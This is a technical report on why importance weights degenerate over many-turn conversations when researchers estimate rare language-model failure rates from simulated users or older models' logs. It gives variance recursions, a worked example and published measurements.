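# Importance weight degeneracy over many-turn conversation histories

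## What it means to reweight a conversation

Importance sampling estimates an average under one probability distribution using samples from another. It weights each sample by its probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second. Statisticians use the method to study rare events, such as the failure of an insurance company or a blackout in a power grid, and researchers have begun to use it to estimate how often a language model produces something harmful. In a conversation between a user and a model, the weight is a product with one factor for each turn, and this product causes most of the method's problems.

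Direct counting is impractical for measuring the rate of rare failures. Owen (2018) calculates in *Monte Carlo* that estimating a failure probability ε with a relative error of 10% takes about 100/ε samples. For ε = 10⁻⁹, that means about 10¹¹ conversations. Rare failures still matter at the scale of deployment. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, give about one harmful output a day.

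The lecture notes *Importance sampling* give an example that proceeds step by step, as a chat does. A random walk drifts downwards by 1 per step on average and stops when it leaves the interval from −5 to 10. A million direct simulations produced no exit at the top, which gave a useless estimate of zero for the probability of such an exit. A million simulations of a walk without drift, each weighted by the product of its step-by-step ratios, gave an estimate of 6.74 × 10⁻¹⁰, give or take 0.33 × 10⁻¹⁰. For a chatbot, the counterpart of the driftless walk might be a user simulator (a language model that plays the user) that pushes harder than real people do, or a copy of the chatbot with weakened safeguards. Either one would produce failures too often, and the weights would correct the estimated failure rate.

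The same correction applies when failures are common enough to count but the only available conversations come from another model or another group of users. A developer about to release a model has logs of its predecessor and none of the new one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues keep the beginning of each logged conversation and regenerate only the next response, so the new model writes that response but everything before it still reflects the old one. OpenAI has compared its models' failure rates on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, with the rates in its own production traffic. It found 95% of the WildChat predictions within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the production rate, a factor of about 11 either way. That is accurate enough to rank kinds of failure whose rates span four orders of magnitude, but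 not to check a rate against a fixed limit. For agents, which act over many steps, *The Replay Gap* (2026) describes plain replay of old logs as an estimator that ignores the distribution shift entirely, and names importance weighting as a standard correction.

### Turns, ratios and the weight

A turn is one user message $u_t$ and the model's reply $a_t$. The history $h_t$ is everything said up to and including turn $t$. A conversation $\tau$ of $T$ turns is the sequence $u_1, a_1, \dots, u_T, a_T$. The target distribution $p$ is the distribution of conversations the estimate is about, and the sampling distribution $q$ is the one the conversations came from. Each pairs a population of users with a model, where "model" includes the system prompt and sampling settings.

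What someone says next depends on what both parties have said so far, so the probability of a whole conversation is a product of conditional probabilities. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, write it with one factor for each user message and one for each reply:

$$p(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(u_t \mid h_{t-1})\; p(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, u_t).$$

The same holds for $q$. Dividing one by the other gives the per-turn ratio $\rho_t$ and the weight $W_T$:

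$$\rho_t = \frac{p(u_t \mid h_{t-1})}{q(u_t \mid h_{t-1})} \cdot \frac{p(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, u_t)}{q(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, u_t)}, \qquad W_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t = \frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}.$$

Real conversations differ in length, but the weights are still correct if the decision to stop depends only on what has already happened. The product then runs to the last turn, as in the random walk. If real users give up sooner than simulated ones, the analyst has to treat leaving as a user action and include its ratio in the product.

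Now let $f(\tau)$ be 1 if the conversation contains the failure and 0 if it does not. The failure rate under $p$ is the average of $f$ under $p$, written $\mathbb{E}_p[f]$. The plain importance-sampled estimate takes $n$ conversations from $q$ and averages $W_T f$ over them. Its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[W_T f] = \sum_{\tau:\, q(\tau)>0} q(\tau)\,\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\, f(\tau) = \sum_{\tau:\, q(\tau)>0} p(\tau) f(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_p[f].$$

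So the estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to the true rate, whatever $q$ is. But how far a single estimate strays from that average depends strongly on $q$.

### The support condition

The last equality above holds only if $q$ covers every failing conversation that $p$ can produce, because the sum runs only over conversations that $q$ can produce. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) states this condition for single replies as $q > 0$ wherever $p \times f > 0$. Owen also gives a "safe harbour" version, $q > 0$ wherever $p > 0$, which works for any outcome. The self-normalised estimate, which divides the weighted sum of outcomes by the sum of the weights, needs the safe-harbour version even if only failures are of interest, because harmless conversations enter its denominator.

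When the condition does not hold, the plain estimate is too low on average by the probability under $p$ of the failing conversations that $q$ cannot produce, and drawing more samples does not reduce this bias. If a simulator never writes in Welsh, for example, the estimate omits failures that only Welsh messages provoke, and no weight in the sample shows that they are missing.

A language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every token (a word or a fragment of one) some positive probability, so in principle the condition holds for its replies. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and top-p sampling, which discards the unlikely tail, can break it. So Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, switched top-p sampling off and set the temperature to 1 before comparing the probabilities that two systems gave to the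 same replies. *The Replay Gap*, however, argues that because a model's possible actions are unbounded text, the model behind the logs gives vanishing probability to most of what the new model would write, which violates the coverage assumption. If those probabilities are tiny but not zero, the estimate remains unbiased, but its variance increases, which may be just as bad when the sample is finite.

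### Which ratios cancel

Suppose first that only the users differ: real people and a simulator talk to the same model under the same settings. Given the same history and the same message, a reply has the same probability under $p$ and under $q$. Every reply factor equals 1, and

$$W_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(u_t \mid h_{t-1})}{q(u_t \mid h_{t-1})}.$$

The replies still matter because the user probabilities depend on histories that include them. The numerator is hard to compute because no one has a formula for what real people type. The analyst has to fit one, and errors in the fit go into every importance weight. A simulator's probabilities can come directly from the language model behind it. The reply factors are better cancelled algebraically than computed. Qi and colleagues found that two software engines running identical model weights assign slightly different probabilities to the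 same tokens, purely because of rounding, and that the discrepancies accumulate along a reply. Recomputing ratios that should equal 1 may therefore add unnecessary noise.

Evaluators often steer a simulator with a control, such as a persona or a label, and Tennenholtz and colleagues analyse how this can go wrong. If the control is a trait fixed before the conversation starts, such as low patience, the reply factors cancel as described. They do not cancel if the control is a label that an annotator attached after reading the entire conversation, such as "ended up frustrated", because the agent's replies in conversations that end in frustration are worse than its replies in general. In their worked example, a shop's agent recommends one of two items, which lead to a purchase 80% and 20% of the time. The logs come from an agent that recommended both equally often, so the simulator learns a purchase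 rate of 50%. A new agent that always recommends the better item should reach 80%, but in simulation it stays at 50%.

If only the model differs, the user factors cancel instead:

$$W_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, u_t)}{q(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, u_t)}.$$

This case is convenient because both sets of probabilities come from language models, so we don't need a probability model of human beings. It assumes that people react only to the text in front of them. If they write differently because they know they are talking to a newer model, the user factors no longer cancel.

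In reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from the results of their actions, this case is called off-policy evaluation. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, define it as evaluating a policy, or rule for choosing actions, from data that a different policy collected. One of their examples is a user's multi-round conversation with a chatbot. The model is the policy and the user is part of the environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000) with the importance-sampling solution and with a per-decision variant that weights each outcome only by the ratios up to its own turn. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2020), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, use the field's usual notation, with π for the target policy, μ for the behaviour policy that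 gathered the data, and $\rho_{1:T}$ for what this report calls $W_T$.

Importance weighting is not always straightforward to apply to dialogue. *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (2021) notes that the behaviour policy is often unknown in practice, so the denominator of the ratio may itself need estimating. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) had to estimate that policy with fitted classifiers. It also simplified the problem by defining actions as choices of tool and style rather than whole texts, and by treating each turn as a separate decision. It did not claim to give unbiased values over long conversations.

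When both the users and the model differ, no terms cancel, and each turn contributes a user ratio times a reply ratio to the weight. This applies when someone uses an older model's conversations with the general public to predict a new model's failures among its own customers.

### From one reply to many turns

The work of Angell and colleagues shows how the cases fit together. Their sampling distribution is an unsafe version of the target model, which they make by altering the model's internal activations so that harmful replies become more likely. Limited computing power kept all their experiments to single-turn queries and to models that do not reason before answering. As future work they propose an extension to several turns. In the present notation it is

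$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, u_t)}{q(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, u_t)}\right) f(\tau)\right].$$

The first user message comes from a dataset, each reply from the unsafe model, and each later user message from a simulator. Only reply ratios appear in the formula, because the same simulator supplies the user's side under $p$ and under $q$. The result is the target model's failure rate in conversation with that simulator. To obtain the rate among real people, one would also have to multiply in the user ratios, which are difficult to estimate.

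Even a single reply ratio is a product. A language model writes one token at a time, and Yang and colleagues accordingly write the weight of an $L$-token reply $y$ as

$$\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{p(y_\ell \mid y_{<\ell})}{q(y_\ell \mid y_{<\ell})}.$$

One badly covered token, or several moderately under-covered ones, can make the whole weight large. If $p$ gives each token of a 500-token reply just 2% more probability than $q$ does, the reply's ratio is $1.02^{500}$, or about 20,000, after a single turn. In practice, ratios above and below 1 partly offset each other, but *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) warns that the ratios of long agent transcripts can still span several orders of magnitude. *OTROPE* (2026), a proposal for off-policy evaluation of language models, avoids likelihoods, partly because long responses make these ratios so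 unstable.

### A running example

We can calculate the weights by hand in a much simpler case. Each user turn is either "pressing" (the user pushes the model towards something it should refuse) or "ordinary". Real users press 20% of the time and the simulator presses 50% of the time, independently at each turn. Both talk to the same model, so the reply factors cancel. Suppose also that real and simulated users word each kind of message the same way, so the ratio depends only on whether the turn is pressing or ordinary. A pressing turn then has ratio 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and an ordinary turn has ratio 0.8/0.5 = 1.6.

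A simulated conversation in which the user presses, then writes something ordinary, then presses again has a weight of 0.4 × 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.256. Real users produce this pattern with probability 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032 and the simulator with probability 0.5³ = 0.125, and the ratio 0.032/0.125 is also 0.256. The conversation counts as about a quarter of a conversation because the simulator produces this pattern about four times as often as real users do.

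The order of the turns makes no difference here, so three-turn conversations can have only four different weights:

| Pressing turns | Probability under the simulator | Weight | Probability among real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 4.096 | 0.512 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 1.024 | 0.384 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.256 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.008 |

In each row, the second column times the third gives the fourth, which is why the reweighted estimate is unbiased. If the model fails exactly when the user presses three times in a row, a thousand simulated conversations contain about 125 failures, each with weight 0.064. The estimated failure rate is then 125 × 0.064 / 1,000 = 0.008, the correct rate for real users. A thousand real conversations would contain only about eight failures. However, the largest weight in the table is already 64 times the smallest, and each additional turn multiplies that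 ratio by four.

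## Why the spread of the weights multiplies with every turn

The precision of an importance-sampled estimate depends on the spread of the weights, which we measure by their variance. Two facts about a single turn let us work out how this variance grows with the number of turns.

### The recursion

The first fact is that the per-turn ratio averages 1 under $q$, whatever has happened before. Write $x$ for everything that could happen at turn $t$, meaning a user message and a reply. If $q$ covers everything that $p$ can produce, then

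$$\mathbb{E}_q[\rho_t \mid h_{t-1}] = \sum_x q(x \mid h_{t-1})\,\frac{p(x \mid h_{t-1})}{q(x \mid h_{t-1})} = \sum_x p(x \mid h_{t-1}) = 1.$$

The history $h_{t-1}$ determines the weight so far, $W_{t-1}$, so $\mathbb{E}_q[W_t \mid h_{t-1}] = W_{t-1}$. The weights therefore form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given the history, equals its present value. Since $W_0 = 1$, the mean weight is 1 at every length.

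The second fact concerns the squares. Let $V_t$ be the variance of $\rho_t$ under $q$ given the history, which is also the chi-squared divergence between $p$ and $q$ at that turn. Because the ratio has mean 1, its average square is $1 + V_t$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_q[W_t^2 \mid h_{t-1}] = W_{t-1}^2\,(1 + V_t).$$

Averaging over histories shows that turn $t$ adds $\mathbb{E}_q[W_{t-1}^2 V_t]$ to the second moment. Adding up the turns and subtracting the squared mean, which is 1, gives an exact formula:

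$$\mathrm{Var}_q(W_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[W_{t-1}^2\, V_t\right].$$

No term is negative, so an extra turn never reduces the variance. If $V_t$ is at least some $\eta > 0$ at every turn and after every history, each turn multiplies the second moment by at least $1+\eta$, and

$$\mathrm{Var}_q(W_T) \ge (1+\eta)^T - 1.$$

A ceiling works the same way: if $V_t$ never exceeds $\kappa$, the variance is at most $(1+\kappa)^T - 1$.

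Tennenholtz and colleagues prove the exact sum and the lower bound for the user ratios of a simulator that they steer with an after-the-fact label. Their proof relies only on each ratio having a conditional mean of 1, so it holds for any product of conditional likelihood ratios, including reply ratios and products of user and reply ratios. The turns need not be independent.

The assumption about $\eta$ is the demanding one. In an example from Tennenholtz and colleagues, users make request A or request B with equal probability. An accommodating agent succeeds with 100% of A requests and 50% of B requests, while a stricter agent succeeds with 50% and 10%. A simulator learns from the first agent's successful conversations and then plays a user who succeeds with the second agent. The ratios are 1.25 for A and 0.5 for B, which gives a variance of 0.125 at this turn. If every turn contributed as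 much, the second moment would be $1.125^{10} \approx 3.2$ after ten turns and about 361 after fifty.

Exponential growth requires a difference between $p$ and $q$ that persists. Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that changing the agent forces $V_t$ above some positive $\eta$, but this does not hold at every turn. Once a purchase has gone through, for instance, later messages cannot change the probability of the label "purchased" under either agent, so their ratios are 1 and $V_t$ is zero.

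### Averages per turn can mislead

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies the same algebra to the tokens of a language model's output. If the ratios at different positions are independent, the variance is $\prod_t (1+\chi^2_t) - 1$, where $\chi^2_t$ is the average chi-squared divergence at position $t$. *VESPO* (2026) explains that naive importance sampling is impractical for training language models because the variance grows exponentially with sequence length.

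Without independence, the product form can overstate or understate the second moment, because the exact sum multiplies $V_t$ by the squared weight of the history before it. In a two-turn example with $V_1 = 0.36$ and a $V_2$ that averages 0.36, the first turn has ratio 1.6 or 0.4 with equal probability under $q$. If $V_2$ is 0.72 after a first ratio of 1.6 and zero after 0.4, the second moment is $1.36 + \tfrac12 \times 1.6^2 \times 0.72 = 2.28$. If those two values of $V_2$ are swapped, the second moment is 1.42. Independence would give 1.85. Averaging $V_t$ over simulated conversations can therefore understate the growth if the simulator departs most from real users in the histories that real users tend to produce, since those histories carry the large weights.

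Exponential growth is also easy to miss when the difference is small. With $V_t = \delta$ at every step, the variance $(1+\delta)^T - 1$ is close to $T\delta$ as long as $T\delta$ is well below 1. For $\delta = 0.001$, the variance is 0.105 after 100 steps, close to the linear value of 0.1, but it reaches 1.7 after 1,000 steps and 147 after 5,000. A conversation can easily contain 5,000 tokens, so a pilot on short replies might not reveal the exponential growth.

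### The running example at fifty turns

With the running example's ratios of 0.4 for a pressing turn and 1.6 for an ordinary one, the per-turn second moment is

$$M = \tfrac12 \times 0.4^2 + \tfrac12 \times 1.6^2 = 1.36.$$

The turns are independent and $V_t$ is always 0.36, so $\mathbb{E}_q[W_T^2] = 1.36^T$ exactly. The table also gives the largest possible weight and the geometric mean of the weights, which is a better guide to a typical weight than the ordinary mean of 1.

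| Turns | Second moment | Standard deviation | Geometric mean | Largest possible weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 0.33 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 22 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 110 |
| 20 | 469 | 22 | 0.012 | 12,000 |
| 50 | 4.75 million | 2,180 | 0.000014 | 16 billion |

These figures assume conversations of fixed length. Suppose each conversation continues after every turn with the same probability under $p$ and $q$, with no upper limit. The second moment is then the average of $1.36^N$ over the random length $N$. It becomes infinite once the average length reaches about 3.8 turns, because $1.36^N$ then grows at least as fast as the probability of length $N$ shrinks. A cap on length makes the variance finite again, but the longest conversations may still account for most of it.

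The variance of a failure-rate estimate depends on $W_T f$, where $f$ marks a failure, and not on the weights alone. This can help the estimate for a while. Suppose a failure occurs exactly when the user presses in each of the first three turns. In three-turn conversations, $W_T f$ has a variance of 0.00045, about 18 times smaller than the 0.0079 of direct sampling from real users. If the conversations run on and the analyst uses the full weight, each later turn multiplies the second moment by 1.36, although nothing in those turns affects whether the failure occurred. By turn 12 the weighted estimate is less precise than direct sampling. (Per-decision weighting would leave out those nine ratios.)

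### Why almost every weight goes to zero

The weights have a mean of 1 at fifty turns, yet a typical one is about 0.000014. Logarithms make it easier to see how both can be true. The log of the weight is a sum of per-turn logs, and in the running example its average change per turn under $q$ is

$$\tfrac12 \ln 0.4 + \tfrac12 \ln 1.6 \approx -0.223.$$

The size of this fall is the KL divergence of $q$ from $p$, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. It is positive whenever the two distributions differ, because the average ratio is 1, which has a log of 0, and the average of the logs is less than the log of the average. Since $e^{-0.223} = 0.8$, the geometric mean of the weights shrinks by a fifth every turn.

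Random variation around this trend grows more slowly. Zhang and colleagues note for tokens that if the log-ratios are independent and equally variable, the variance of their sum grows in proportion to the number of terms. The standard deviation therefore grows with the square root of that number, and for the log-weight here it is $0.693\sqrt{T}$. At fifty turns the log-weight averages −11.2 with a standard deviation of 4.9, and about 0.8% of simulated conversations have a weight above 1.

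The average weight under $q$ is 1, so a few conversations with very large weights must offset the many with weights below 1. Real users press in a fifth of their turns, so 58% of real fifty-turn conversations contain at most ten pressing turns. The simulator produces such a conversation about once in 84,000 attempts, and its weight is at least 15,000. Any set of conversations contributes an expected weight under $q$ equal to its probability under $p$, so these rare conversations account for 58% of the total expected weight. A sample of 10,000 simulated conversations has about an 11% chance of including even one.

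The variance comes from even rarer conversations. About two thirds of the second moment at fifty turns comes from conversations with at most three pressing turns. Fewer than 1% of real conversations have so few, and only about one in 54 billion simulated conversations does. So a sample of any practical size will show far less spread than the 2,180 in the table.

This pattern also limits the common approximation that treats the weight as lognormal. Xie, Ma and Wang (2019) use it in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* to illustrate the exponential growth with independent steps. By the central limit theorem, the sum of the log-ratios is approximately normal, so the weight is approximately lognormal, and they give its variance as $\exp(T V_{\log}) - 1$, where $V_{\log}$ is the variance of one log-ratio. The growth is exponential,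 as the formula predicts, but in the running example, where $V_{\log} = 0.48$, the formula gives about 27 billion at fifty turns, while the true value is 4.75 million. The normal approximation describes the middle of the distribution well, but the second moment comes from the far tail. Forecasts are more accurate when computed directly from $M$, if it is available.

### What holds when turns depend on each other

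Turns in a real conversation depend on earlier ones. A user who has just received a refusal may press harder, and the model's reply affects what follows. Liu and colleagues prove their results for a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends on the past only through the current state.

Their Theorem 3 covers the collapse to zero. Let $c$ be the KL divergence of the behaviour policy from the target policy at a single step, averaged over the states that the chain visits in the long run under the behaviour policy. Then, with probability 1,

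$$\lim_{T \to \infty} (W_T)^{1/T} = e^{-c}.$$

The proof applies a law of large numbers for Markov chains to the average log-ratio, which converges to $-c$. If the policies differ, $c$ is positive, so the weight tends to zero. The estimate from a single trajectory also tends to zero, even though its expected value remains correct at every length. The theorem requires the log-ratio to vary continuously with the state and action, and the chain to be Harris ergodic. Roughly, such a chain keeps returning to every region of its state space, does not cycle, and settles into a stable long-run distribution.

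Theorem 4 concerns the variance of the plain importance-sampled estimate. The argument for its lower bound is short. Let $Y$ be the estimate from one trajectory and $v$ its true mean. Values of $Y$ below $v/2$ can contribute at most $v/2$ to the mean, so the larger values must contribute at least $v/2$. If these larger values occur with probability $\varepsilon$, their average is at least $v/(2\varepsilon)$, and the second moment of $Y$ is at least $v^2/(4\varepsilon)$. The downward trend of the log-weight makes $\varepsilon$ exponentially small. For every $T$ beyond some threshold $T_0$, Liu and colleagues obtain

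$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) \ge \frac{v^2}{4}\exp\!\left(\frac{T c^2}{8\,c_1^2\,\|B\|_\infty}\right) - v^2.$$

The constants $c_1$ and $\|B\|_\infty$ reflect how strongly the current state can influence later log-ratios. For the upper bound, if the average squared ratio is at most $M$ in every state (written $M_\rho^2$ in the paper), the variance is at most $T^2 M^T - v^2$. The factor $T^2$ appears because the return sums a reward of up to 1 at each step. It drops out when each conversation has a single yes-or-no outcome.

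The lower bound also assumes that the chain is pulled back towards a central set of states at a geometric rate (a "drift" condition) and that the log-ratios are bounded above and below. For the average weight in the running example, even the most favourable constants guarantee growth of only about 1.3% a turn, compared with the true 36%. The factor of one quarter also keeps the bound below zero, where it gives no information, for roughly the first 107 turns. The bound is useful because it proves that the growth is exponential for a broad class of processes.

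Whether a conversation belongs to that class depends on what counts as its state. Each turn makes the full history longer, so a full history never recurs, and a chain whose states are full histories cannot be Harris ergodic. The theorems apply if everything relevant to the next turn fits into a summary that recurs, such as the current topic and the user's mood.

The recursion and a version of the collapse result both hold without such a summary. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, study how two forecasters' predictions converge as evidence accumulates. They base their main proof on an identity which, in the present notation, makes the expected fall in $\ln W_t$ at each turn, given the history, equal to the KL divergence of $q$ from $p$ at that turn. If this divergence stays above a fixed positive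 number and the log-ratios are bounded, the law of large numbers for martingales implies that the weight goes to zero exponentially fast, however the turns depend on the past.

Dependence on the whole history also limits how much a better estimator can help. Xie and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Jiang and Li that, when the state is the entire history, no estimator can guarantee an error that grows only polynomially with length. This is a worst-case result, and particular conversations may have structure that makes estimation easier.

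### When the growth is not exponential

A turn whose ratio is always 1 adds nothing to the variance. The exponent therefore depends on the number of turns at which $p$ and $q$ differ, which may be much smaller than the total number of turns. If the simulator in the running example imitated real users perfectly after turn three, the second moment would stay at $1.36^3 \approx 2.5$ however long the conversation lasted.

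Tennenholtz and colleagues prove a result of this kind for simulators with better-chosen controls. Before the conversation, the evaluator fixes the user's initial state, such as a mood, and a profile of how that state reacts to what the agent does. A low-patience profile, for example, might make the mood worsen after each misunderstanding. The agent sees only the text, so its action probabilities do not depend on the hidden mood and cancel when one calculates the probability of the next user message. That probability is therefore the same for the old agent and the new one, and the user ratio is exactly 1 at every turn. The theorem assumes that the simulator has learned real users' behaviour without error. Any error would produce ratios other than 1, and its effects would compound as before.

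Growth can also slow or stop if $p$ and $q$ become more alike as the conversation goes on. For independent turns the second moment is $\prod_t(1+V_t)$, which stays finite exactly when the sum of the $V_t$ is finite. If $V_t = 0.36/t^2$, the second moment never exceeds 1.71. If $V_t = 0.36/t$, the sum diverges, but the second moment grows only like $T^{0.36}$ and is about 4.6 at fifty turns.

For independent turns at which $p$ and $q$ can produce the same outputs, a related theorem of Kakutani's gives the condition under which the weights go to zero. If the squared Hellinger distances between $p$ and $q$, summed over all turns, have a finite total, the weights converge to a positive limit. If the total is infinite, the weights go to zero, and someone who saw an endless conversation could tell with certainty which distribution it came from. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*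 (2012) connects the theorem to a wider family of divergences, and *Equivalence-Singularity Dichotomy in Markov Measures* (2021) gives a criterion for dependent steps that also uses a sum of local Hellinger distances.

The weights can have a large variance even if they do not collapse, because Hellinger distance is much less sensitive than chi-squared divergence to rare events with enormous ratios. Suppose that at each turn $t \ge 2$ real users send a certain message with probability $1/t^2$, the simulator sends it with probability $1/t^5$, and they otherwise behave alike. The Hellinger total is finite, so the weights do not collapse. But $V_t$ is roughly $t$, and the second moment grows faster than any exponential.

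Differences between $p$ and $q$ shrink over a conversation when both contain the same types of user in different proportions. Suppose that 20% of real users and 50% of simulated ones are pushy, that each user keeps the same type throughout, and that real and simulated users of a given type behave identically. Early messages give evidence about the type, so their ratios differ from 1. As the history reveals the type, the next message's probabilities under $p$ and $q$ become more similar. The weight of any history is an average of 0.4 and 1.6, weighted by how likely each type is given that history, so it always stays between those values. The second moment is at most 1.36, even after fifty turns. In the running example, the same proportions apply afresh at every turn, and the second moment reaches 4.75 million.

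## How large the per-turn ratios are in language-model conversations

The growth formula requires a value for $M$, the per-turn second moment, and the running example's 1.36 was invented. The few measurements that exist for language models come from single replies, short shopping chats and training runs unrelated to safety.

Importance weighting has worked best on single replies. Angell and colleagues sampled from an unsafe version of the target model and estimated rates of harmful output near 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. Direct sampling would need 10 to 20 times as many, or 5,000 to 10,000. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, even 10,000 direct samples contain only one harmful reply on average, so either method gives little more than the order of magnitude at these sample sizes.

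At $M = 1.36$, eight to ten extra turns irrelevant to the failure would eliminate a tenfold to twentyfold advantage over direct sampling.

### Word counts in shopping conversations

Tennenholtz and colleagues ran the most informative multi-turn experiment. They used ConvApparel-V2, a collection of conversations in which paid participants shopped with an AI assistant as if for themselves. Thirteen of the assistants sold footwear, each with its own system prompt. The simulators learned from conversations with nine of these and then talked to the other four: a dry technical expert, a sympathetic listener, a distractible rambler and an "efficient matchmaker" limited to 40 words. Real people had also talked to these four, and their 1,267 conversations provide a human benchmark for assistants that were new to the simulators.

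The simulators were copies of Google's Gemini 2.5, fine-tuned on users' messages. The standard kind receives a label summarising the whole conversation before the conversation begins. The alternative kind infers the user's mood, mental load and intention from the history before it writes each message. Each kind has two versions, one of which also reads the assistant's system prompt.

For each conversation length, Tennenholtz and colleagues calculated the variance in the total number of words each user wrote, then divided the variance for simulated users by the variance for real users. A ratio of 1 means the two variances are equal. The table compares the standard simulator, which does not see the assistant's prompt, with the best one, which sees the prompt and tracks the user's state.

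| Turns | Standard simulator | 95% interval | Best simulator | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 0.34 to 3.00 | 1.03 | 0.81 to 1.38 |
| 3 | 2.36 | 0.39 to 4.84 | 0.99 | 0.91 to 1.19 |
| 4 | 3.52 | 0.56 to 4.89 | 1.05 | 0.74 to 1.52 |
| 5 | 4.89 | 1.25 to 8.30 | 1.02 | 0.59 to 1.90 |
| 6 or more | 7.19 | 1.18 to 16.27 | 1.07 | 0.93 to 1.57 |

The standard simulator's figure grows by a factor of about 1.42 per turn, and the best simulator's by about 1.01, but the intervals are very wide. The standard simulator's interval includes 1 at two, three and four turns, and runs from 1.18 to 16.27 in the last row. That row pools all conversations of six turns or more, and the growth calculation treats them all as having six. Without that row, the standard simulator's figure still grows by a factor of 1.41 per turn from two turns to five.

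Word count is only a proxy for the weights, as Tennenholtz and colleagues acknowledge, so the factor of 1.42 is not an estimate of $M$. The variance of word count can be too high for mundane reasons. The standard simulator wrote 25.4 words per turn with the matchmaker, where people wrote 11.7, and 8.8 with the technical expert, where people wrote 12.0, so pooling the assistants spreads out the totals. Word count can also miss a mismatch completely, since a simulator may write the right number of words but choose words that no shopper would use.

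### A direct estimate of the weights

Tennenholtz and colleagues also estimated the weights themselves, for the user's side of the conversation. They avoided the need for a probability model of human writing by applying Bayes' rule. Suppose the standard simulator has learned exactly how users of the old assistants write, given the label $z$. The target is how users of the new assistant write, given the same label. The probability of the message without the label is the same in both cases, so it cancels and leaves

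$$\rho_t = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(z \mid h_{t-1}, u_t)\,/\,P_{\text{new}}(z \mid h_{t-1})}{P_{\text{old}}(z \mid h_{t-1}, u_t)\,/\,P_{\text{old}}(z \mid h_{t-1})}.$$

The numerator is the factor by which the message changes the probability of the label when the user is talking to the new assistant, and the denominator is the same factor for the training assistants. These probabilities came from two classifiers, one trained on the logs of the training assistants (seven here, though the main experiment lists nine) and the other on the logs of the four new assistants. The simulator then held 1,000 conversations with each new assistant. The first two columns below give the published results for the standard simulator, and the other two are calculated from them.

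| Turns | Variance of the weight | Second moment | Growth since the previous turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 ± 0.05 | 1.24 | |
| 3 | 0.67 ± 0.11 | 1.67 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 1.82 ± 0.28 | 2.82 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 5.14 ± 0.72 | 6.14 | 2.18 |

The growth accelerates, which the geometric lower bound allows. If $M$ were constant, every entry in the last column would be the same. Extrapolating from the first two turns gives a per-turn factor of $\sqrt{1.24} \approx 1.11$ and a predicted variance of 0.71 at five turns, about a seventh of the measured value. Forecasts for longer conversations are even less certain. At ten turns the second moment would be about 38 if growth continued at the first five turns' average of 1.44 per turn, and about 300 if it stayed at 2.18 after turn five.

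The acceleration may be real, either because later messages reveal more about how a conversation will end or because the heavily weighted histories are the ones in which the two groups of users differ most. But it may also come from classifier errors, which multiply along a conversation just as true ratios do. Training both classifiers on separate halves of the same assistants' logs would test this, because every true ratio would then be 1 and any variance would be classifier error.

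The variance also rose with conversation length when the simulators were built on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, instead of Gemini, from 0.19 at two turns to 3.81 at five. Showing the standard Gemini simulator the assistant's prompt reduced the five-turn variance from 5.14 to 0.94. The variance was 0.05 for the simulator that both tracks the user's state and reads the prompt.

The last number is for simulators that track the user's state. For these, Tennenholtz and colleagues calculated the weight relative to the sequence of states, not the label. In theory this weight is exactly 1, and they attribute the remaining 0.05 to imperfect learning and classifier error. More importantly, all these figures assume that the simulator writes as real users do once the label or state is fixed. Any other difference in topic, phrasing or typing errors adds further ratios that the classifiers do not measure,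 so the full weight between simulated and real users is probably more variable than the table suggests.

### A lower bound from simple counts

Published percentages can show that some of this missing variance exists. Take any yes-or-no feature of a conversation, such as whether the user refines a request step by step. If it occurs in a fraction $a$ of real conversations and a fraction $b$ of simulated ones, then the average weight of the simulated conversations with the feature is $a/b$, and the average weight of the rest is $(1-a)/(1-b)$. Replacing each weight with its group's average can only reduce the variance, so

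$$\mathrm{Var}_q(W_T) \ge \frac{(a-b)^2}{b(1-b)}.$$

In conversations with the matchmaker, 41.3% of real users refined their requests step by step, but only 8.8% of the standard simulator's users did. The variance of the full weight is therefore at least 1.32, in conversations that average between three and four turns. Using the nearest ends of the two percentages' intervals lowers the bound to 0.64. Part of the gap may be due to a difference between the assistants, because the simulated users talked to a fine-tuned stand-in for the matchmaker.

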